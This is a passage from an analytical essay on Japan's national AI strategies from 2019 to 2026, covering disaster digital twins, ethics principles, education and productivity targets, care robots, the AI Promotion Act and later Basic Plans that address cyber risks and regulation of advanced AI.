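AI Strategy 2021 added a fifth objective, Strategic Objective 0, which is to protect lives and property as far as possible in pandemics and large disasters. COVID-19 had exposed what the strategy called a fatal delay in digitalisation in government and business. Organisations sent information on paper, data ownership was unclear, and the rules for sharing data in an emergency were inadequate. The strategy acknowledged that Japan would have to solve these problems before AI could help much. The plan was to rely mainly on existing programmes in the first year and to consider new ones from fiscal 2022.

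The Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022), published on 22 April, gave the details. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022), an official English overview, lists the five members of the expert group that reviewed the strategy. Hiroaki Kitano, who had also helped lead the drafting of the Social Principles, chaired the group.

The central proposal was to build "digital twins", computer models of real places that sensors keep up to date. For disasters, the plan was to link models of the weather and terrain, landslides, people's movements, rescue work, damaged infrastructure, evacuation, supplies and cooperation between authorities. After an earthquake, for example, a landslide forecast would show which roads were likely to close, and therefore where ambulances and food deliveries would get stuck. Officials could test a response in the model before trying it. In normal times,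 cities and companies could use the same models for planning.

The proposal addresses a real need, but it depends on communications and electricity that survive the disaster, and on Japan's agencies sharing data continuously, which they had not done during the pandemic.

The strategy also called for companies to expand abroad and for Japan to connect its data systems with those of partner countries. Companies would gain customers to replace those lost as Japan's population shrank, and their foreign operations could keep running if a disaster struck Japan.

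"Planetary resilience" extended the idea to climate change, biodiversity loss and unstable food supplies. Possible uses of AI included forecasting electricity demand and reducing the environmental damage from farming. The target is to apply AI to sustainability, with no quantity or date, so almost any environmental project would meet it.

The third part was "responsible AI", meaning systems that are fair, transparent and secure. The strategy called for more work on explainable AI, which helps people understand why a system produced a result, and federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without gathering it in one place. Both would make it easier to use AI with sensitive information, including across borders.

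### The three assumptions

The 2022 drafters also asked why Japanese companies were not using AI more, and wanted them to drop three assumptions.

The first misconception was that AI replaces people. Most jobs require broad judgement or leave no room for error, so a company that looks only for complete replacements will find few uses. The drafters recommended using AI to help staff instead. The second was that only engineers can understand AI. The drafters replied that managers can learn from what other businesses have done and can buy existing products. The third was that success depends entirely on having a lot of data. A company can launch a service, collect data from its users, improve the AI and so attract more users. The strategy cites a business book on such loops co-written by Kazuhiro Obara, a member of the expert group.

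The first point qualifies the demographic case for AI. The original depictions of Society 5.0 included driverless cars and factory robots that needed no operators. If AI mostly assists people instead, it relieves a labour shortage only to the extent that it helps each worker do more.

### Ethics and reliability

AI Strategy 2019 devotes one page to ethics. It sets the tasks of establishing the seven Social Principles in Japan by fiscal 2020 and building an international framework for such principles by fiscal 2021. The second task includes preventing "ethics dumping", the practice of moving unethical research to countries with weak rules.

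The strategy pays somewhat more attention to risk than the page count suggests. Elsewhere the drafters planned research on "Trusted Quality AI", tools for detecting biased data, and lessons in critical thinking so that students would not take an AI's results at face value. But their reasons were often commercial or concerned with public acceptance. They expected reliable AI to give Japan a competitive advantage, and warned that people would not widely accept AI without security and ethics. The Cabinet Office's November slides, *「ＡＩ戦略 2019」の概要と取組状況* (2019), explain that Japan wrote the Social Principles to dispel public anxiety about AI and promote its use.

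The 2021 revision notes that ethical problems had led companies to suspend or rethink several AI services. It includes plans to consider regulation, standards, guidelines and audits that would strengthen Japanese industry and make AI more acceptable to the public. Another aim is to work with other countries so that new rules would not restrict Japan's economy too much. The 2022 strategy repeats this aim, a year after the European Commission proposed binding rules with fines of up to €30 million.

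In 2022 the Government of Japan listed "concern over the reliability of AI" among the obstacles to its adoption. The Cabinet Office overview also says that people in Japan tend to expect excessively high quality from AI. But the government hoped that a reputation for safe, high-quality AI would help Japanese companies sell their services at home and abroad.

This way of thinking can still produce useful protections. The drafters proposed making systems easier to explain, considering ethics at the design stage and auditing AI while it is in use. A company may also invest more in safety if customers will pay for it. Problems arise when the person at risk is not the customer. A bank may be satisfied with a program that unfairly rejects some loan applicants, who did not choose it and may not know it exists. An explanation and a chance to appeal might help them, but greater public confidence in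 AI would not. In all three strategies, the stated goal for ethics is to spread the Social Principles and build international cooperation, not to reduce the number of people harmed or to compensate them.

### Can technology solve the problems alone?

The strategies warn against relying too much on technology, but the official English translation of the 2019 strategy garbles the warning. It describes ageing, population decline and decaying infrastructure as "not problems that can be solved with technologies such as AI", which, read literally, would undermine the whole strategy. The Japanese introduction, which the Promotion Council reprinted in 2021, has *テクノロジーのみで*, "by technology alone", but the translators left out "alone". The drafters meant that technology could help if Japan changed its social institutions at the same time. The 2022 translation keeps the qualification, stating that Japan's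 crises "cannot be overcome by AI alone".

This is further evidence against the charge that officials believed in technology alone. They acted on the warning most clearly in education, where they planned changes to the curriculum, university funding and admissions, and training to help women participate more in society. In health and long-term care, the 2019 measures are mostly data systems, new devices, trials and staff training. They include nothing on carers' pay or nursing home staffing levels.

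## Results and later policy, 2023–2026

AI Strategy 2019 set many of its deadlines for 2025. The government did best in schools, where it controls the curriculum, and much worse in farming and productivity, where results depended on other people's decisions.

### Targets and outcomes

The computing subject Information I became compulsory in high schools in April 2022, and the national university entrance examination included it from January 2025. Both dates match the 2019 plan. Younger pupils received computers ahead of schedule, which the pandemic explains better than the AI strategy does. In late 2019 the government planned to give every child in elementary and junior high school a device by fiscal 2023. After COVID-19 closed the schools, it moved the deadline forward to March 2021, and nearly every municipality met it.

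MEXT began certifying university courses in mathematics, data science and AI in 2021 and had approved several hundred by 2024. The targets for 2025 were for all 500,000 graduates a year to know the basics and for 250,000 to be able to apply AI in their own field. Certification does not show whether these targets were met, because it only establishes that a university offers a sound course.

The goal of retraining a million workers a year is harder to check, because the government changed what it counted. In 2022 it adopted a target of 2.3 million people with digital skills over the five years to fiscal 2026. That total includes designers, software engineers and security specialists as well as data scientists.

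The target was for almost all commercial farmers to use data by 2025. The agriculture ministry's 2023 survey found that 26.1% of farm businesses did so. The survey covered many small farms that the target excluded, so the true gap is smaller than it looks, but still wide.

The 2019 strategy had no target for the share of people using AI. The communications ministry's 2025 white paper reports that 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI in fiscal 2024, up from 9.1% a year earlier. The share was 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Adoption is lowest in some of the strategy's priority fields. *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports figures from a government expert panel that put the use of generative AI at 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport. These rates leave out older kinds of AI, such as software that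 reads medical scans, so they understate the use of AI as the 2019 drafters understood it.

Productivity grew about 3% a year between 2017 and 2023, including inflation, about half the 6% that the strategy's drafters had said Japan needed. The Japan Productivity Center's international comparison put output per hour at $47.5 in 2017 and $56.8 in 2023. Japan's rank in the OECD fell from 20th of 36 members to 29th of 38. Investment, prices and the mix of industries all affect productivity, so these figures cannot show whether the AI measures worked, but they do show that the radical change in Japanese industry had not happened.

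Officials now expect less from the technology. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office cites one forecast that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI will raise labour productivity by 1.3% a year, and another that they will cut working hours by 17.2% on average, equal to the work of about 12 million people. A footnote in the Cabinet Office text of the 2026 AI plan gives a smaller official estimate, that faster adoption of AI would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

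### Long-term care as the test

Elderly care is where AI should be most likely to make up for missing workers, because the shortage is severe and the government has subsidised devices for years. Most of the evidence is about robots, which in Japanese policy include motorised lifts, walking aids and bed sensors that warn staff when a resident gets up. Some of these devices use AI, but many do not.

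Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka published one of the first statistical studies of how robots affect nursing home staffing, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). They used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots. A home does not choose its prefecture's subsidy, so staffing differences that match the subsidies are more likely to come from the robots. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because well-run homes may both buy robots and keep their staff.

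They found that robots increased employment. Nursing homes that adopted robots had more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and less difficulty keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload. The method works only if the subsidies affected staffing solely through robots, and it would fail if prefectures with generous subsidies also helped nursing homes in other ways.

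In a later paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), the same team followed homes over time and recorded which devices they used for which tasks. Employment and staff retention again rose with adoption, and rose most with monitoring devices. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need human contact, and homes used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores.

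James Wright's fieldwork, in which robots made extra work for carers, seems to contradict this. The findings are easier to reconcile when the devices are considered separately. Wright watched staff use a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid that led exercises, all of which someone had to fetch and supervise. A bed sensor stays in place and saves night staff from checking on people who are asleep. Monitoring was always the easier half of the Society 5.0 care example, and it has the strongest evidence of benefit.

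Robots therefore seem to improve care and help nursing homes recruit and keep staff. This is useful in a country short of carers, but it differs from the replacement of workers that the demographic argument implied. Homes with robots may also be taking staff from homes without them.

The health and labour ministry has been cautious about how far technology can reduce staffing. Since April 2024 it has let some private care homes employ 0.9 care workers for every three residents instead of one, a cut of 10% at most. The homes must use monitoring sensors and other aids, and show in a trial that care has not suffered and that staff are not under more strain. The ministry counted about 2.13 million care workers in October 2023, slightly fewer than a year before and some 320,000 short of its forecast need for fiscal 2025. Even if every care service could cut staffing by 10%, that need would fall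 by only about 245,000 workers.

### ChatGPT and the change of course

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months after the government published AI Strategy 2022. AI Strategy 2019 had focused on data from factories, farms and hospitals. Now a single model trained largely on internet text could write, translate and program, and office workers could use it without the sector-by-sector preparation that the strategies had planned.

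The governing Liberal Democratic Party reacted before the ministries did. In April 2023, a party project team led by Masaaki Taira, with Akihisa Shiozaki as its secretary-general, published a white paper that called for a new national strategy. The team wanted Japan to adopt foreign models quickly while building its own computing power, data and expertise. It also wanted the government to consider legal rules for the most serious risks.

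In May 2023 the government formed an AI Strategy Council of outside experts. Its members included Hiroaki Kitano and Arisa Ema, who had both helped write the Social Principles. That month Japan also hosted the G7 summit and started the Hiroshima AI Process, which by the end of the year had produced voluntary international principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

### What became of the Social Principles

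The Social Principles survived in three later kinds of document, but with less and less detail.

| Document | Kept from 2019 | Changed or added | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guidelines for Business, April 2024 | All three values and the subjects of all seven principles | Safety becomes a principle; fairness, transparency and accountability become separate ones; duties for developers, providers and business users | Little of substance |
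| AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Transparency, international cooperation, support for innovation | Research capacity and competitiveness as legal aims; government powers to investigate and advise | The list of three values |
| AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | A reference to the Social Principles; human dignity | "Trustworthy AI" as a national selling point | The list of seven principles; "AI-Ready Society" |
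| Second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 | The same reference; human dignity | "Trial, learning and iteration" as a principle; a review of the Social Principles | The same |

The 2024 guidelines are the closest successor to the 2019 Social Principles. The communications and economy ministries merged three earlier sets of guidelines, including the 2017 draft for AI developers, into a single voluntary text with ten principles. The ministries asked each company to follow seven of the principles and to work with the rest of society on the other three, which cover education, fair competition and innovation. This corrected a weakness of the 2019 text, which often left unclear who was responsible.

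The idea of a stop button, which the 2019 council had rejected, is also returning in the guidelines. On 30 October 2026 the communications ministry began revising them for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and for robots. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), officials proposed measures such as giving agents as few permissions as possible and stopping them when something goes wrong, with separate tasks for developers, providers and users. The new version is due in March 2027.

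The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says the law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about its risks. The Act lets the government investigate abuses and give companies guidance and advice, but contains no penalties. It also requires the government to write a Basic Plan on AI.

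The Cabinet adopted the first such plan on 23 December 2025. In the text that the Cabinet Office prepared for ministers, the first of three principles is to promote innovation and deal with risk together, to realise the ideals of the Social Principles. Several subjects from the seven Social Principles reappear as policy measures, including AI literacy from primary school onwards, privacy and preventing people from being left behind, but the text does not repeat or rank the principles themselves.

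The principle of fair competition changed the most. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) turns the 2019 worry about dominant countries and companies into an argument for "AI Sovereignty", meaning that Japan should avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company, above all in government, defence and critical infrastructure. The 2019 concern included small companies that cannot compete with large platforms, but such companies matter to the sovereignty argument only if they help to make Japan more self-reliant.

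The government has also moved further from the principle against military AI that the 2019 council discussed and dropped. The 2026 plan calls for the defence ministry to make the fullest possible use of data and AI, but also supports international talks that weigh humanitarian concerns against security.

The Second Plan includes the first formal notice that the Social Principles may need to change. It assigns the Cabinet Office and other ministries to consider what form the principles should take in a society built around AI, and which decisions people should keep for themselves. A footnote lists three arrangements under discussion, without choosing among them: a person takes part in each task, a person supervises while AI carries out the work, or a person directs AI as a tool and keeps the initiative. The 2019 council's question about whether human involvement should be compulsory is open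 again now that AI can plan and carry out whole tasks.

### From public anxiety to cyberattacks

The first Basic Plan's reasoning about risk is close to that of 2019. The plan lists many dangers, including false output, discrimination, crime, over-dependence, job losses and cyberattacks. It says the government must make AI safe and dispel the public's anxiety so that people will be willing to try it. The one concrete change it proposes is to immediately double the staff of the AI Safety Institute, the government body that evaluates AI models. The benchmark is the British institute, which had more than 200 people.

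Six months later, on 19 June 2026, the government released a draft revision of the plan that put more emphasis on cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the drafters had in mind advanced models such as Claude Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic. The version ministers considered on 10 July refers to "high-performance AI" and does not name a model. The Cabinet approved the plan on 14 July, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026).

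The document describes AI that finds unknown weaknesses in software, plans an attack and corrects its own mistakes. It also mentions failures that spread from one system to another, and unclear responsibility when an agent causes harm. Its remedies include testing important government systems with advanced AI, warning operators of critical infrastructure, and having the AI Safety Institute assess what new models can do in cyberattacks. The stated purpose of these measures is to prevent damage. Public acceptance matters less here, since an attack on a power company would hurt people whether or not they trusted AI.

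The plan also directs ministries to expand public advice services for people harmed by AI, encourage companies to handle complaints, and continue studying who should be liable. The earlier strategies had mostly left such people without a remedy. At the same time, the government was seeking to let companies share personal data without consent for AI development that counts as producing statistics. This reflects the older complaint that data protection holds back useful AI, but companies that break the conditions would face financial penalties.

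The government went further on 11 November, when a working group proposed that the law require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the state. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that officials could first issue recommendations and then orders, with penalties for companies that disobeyed. On 27 November the government outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are the likely targets. Shiozaki, who had helped lead the party's team in 2023, spoke at the working group's 27 November meeting as a state minister at the Cabinet Office.

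The bill had not reached the Diet by the end of November. If it passes, it will end the purely voluntary approach for the most capable systems, but not for AI in general. This would be a limited break with past policy, since METI had objected only to binding rules for all sectors, and only for the time being. Legislators must also decide how capable a system has to be before the duties apply. The 2019 council could leave AI undefined because no company faced a penalty.

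The known contents of the bill concern large-scale harm from a few powerful models, so they would do little for a bank customer unfairly refused a loan by a less powerful program. Both Basic Plans also still list promoting AI use as the first task, and Japan's stated ambition is to become the world's "most AI-friendly country".

### The old bet under new names

Official assessments of Japan's lag in AI have become more severe. AI Strategy 2019 compared Japan with the United States and China. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), the government acknowledged in December 2025 that smaller economies had also overtaken Japan and that the gap was growing every year. The Second Plan reports rapid growth in the use of AI at large companies and research institutes, but concedes that up to 2025 Japan had fallen further behind in both use and private investment.

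Later policy promotes "vertical AI" and "physical AI", and largely repeats the 2019 strategy's bet on "real-world industry". Vertical AI means systems for one field that learn from the records and unwritten know-how of its workers. Physical AI means robots, vehicles and other machines that act on such knowledge. Both rely on Japan's supposed advantage in workplace data that internet companies have not collected. In July 2026 the government chose 19 fields for intensive support, including drug development and police work, partly to relieve labour shortages, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026).

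The money involved is larger, with the government assuming public and private investment of 23.1 trillion yen in vertical AI and 10.5 trillion in physical AI, mainly robots, by fiscal 2040. The Second Plan's targets for people are vaguer than those in the 2019 strategy, which had a pyramid with a number at every level. The plan describes five kinds of AI personnel without giving a number for any of them. Ministers promise to set benchmarks and monitor them, and the expert panel was moving to create a working group on indicators in the autumn of 2026.

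The official case for AI still begins with population decline, followed by weak investment and stagnant wages, but it now also emphasizes national strength. The government intends to revise its main security documents by the end of 2026 and to declare that Japan will become the leading AI nation after the United States and China. Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that the documents will also call for less reliance on foreign AI and for technology that other countries cannot do without.

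Society 5.0 has fared worse than the policies it inspired. Neither AI Basic Plan uses the term. In the Sixth Basic Plan for science, it was the name for the society Japan was trying to build. The Cabinet adopted the Seventh on 27 March 2026 for fiscal 2026 to 2030. It has a new vision, which its drafters wrote while "keeping in mind" the existing Society 5.0. The Cabinet Office text describes a prosperous and secure society with sustained growth, in which people can pursue well-being in their own ways. This vision restores economic growth, which the Sixth Plan had left out of its definition, and adds national security. Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026) reports that the plan is also the first in the series to promote research with both civilian and military uses.
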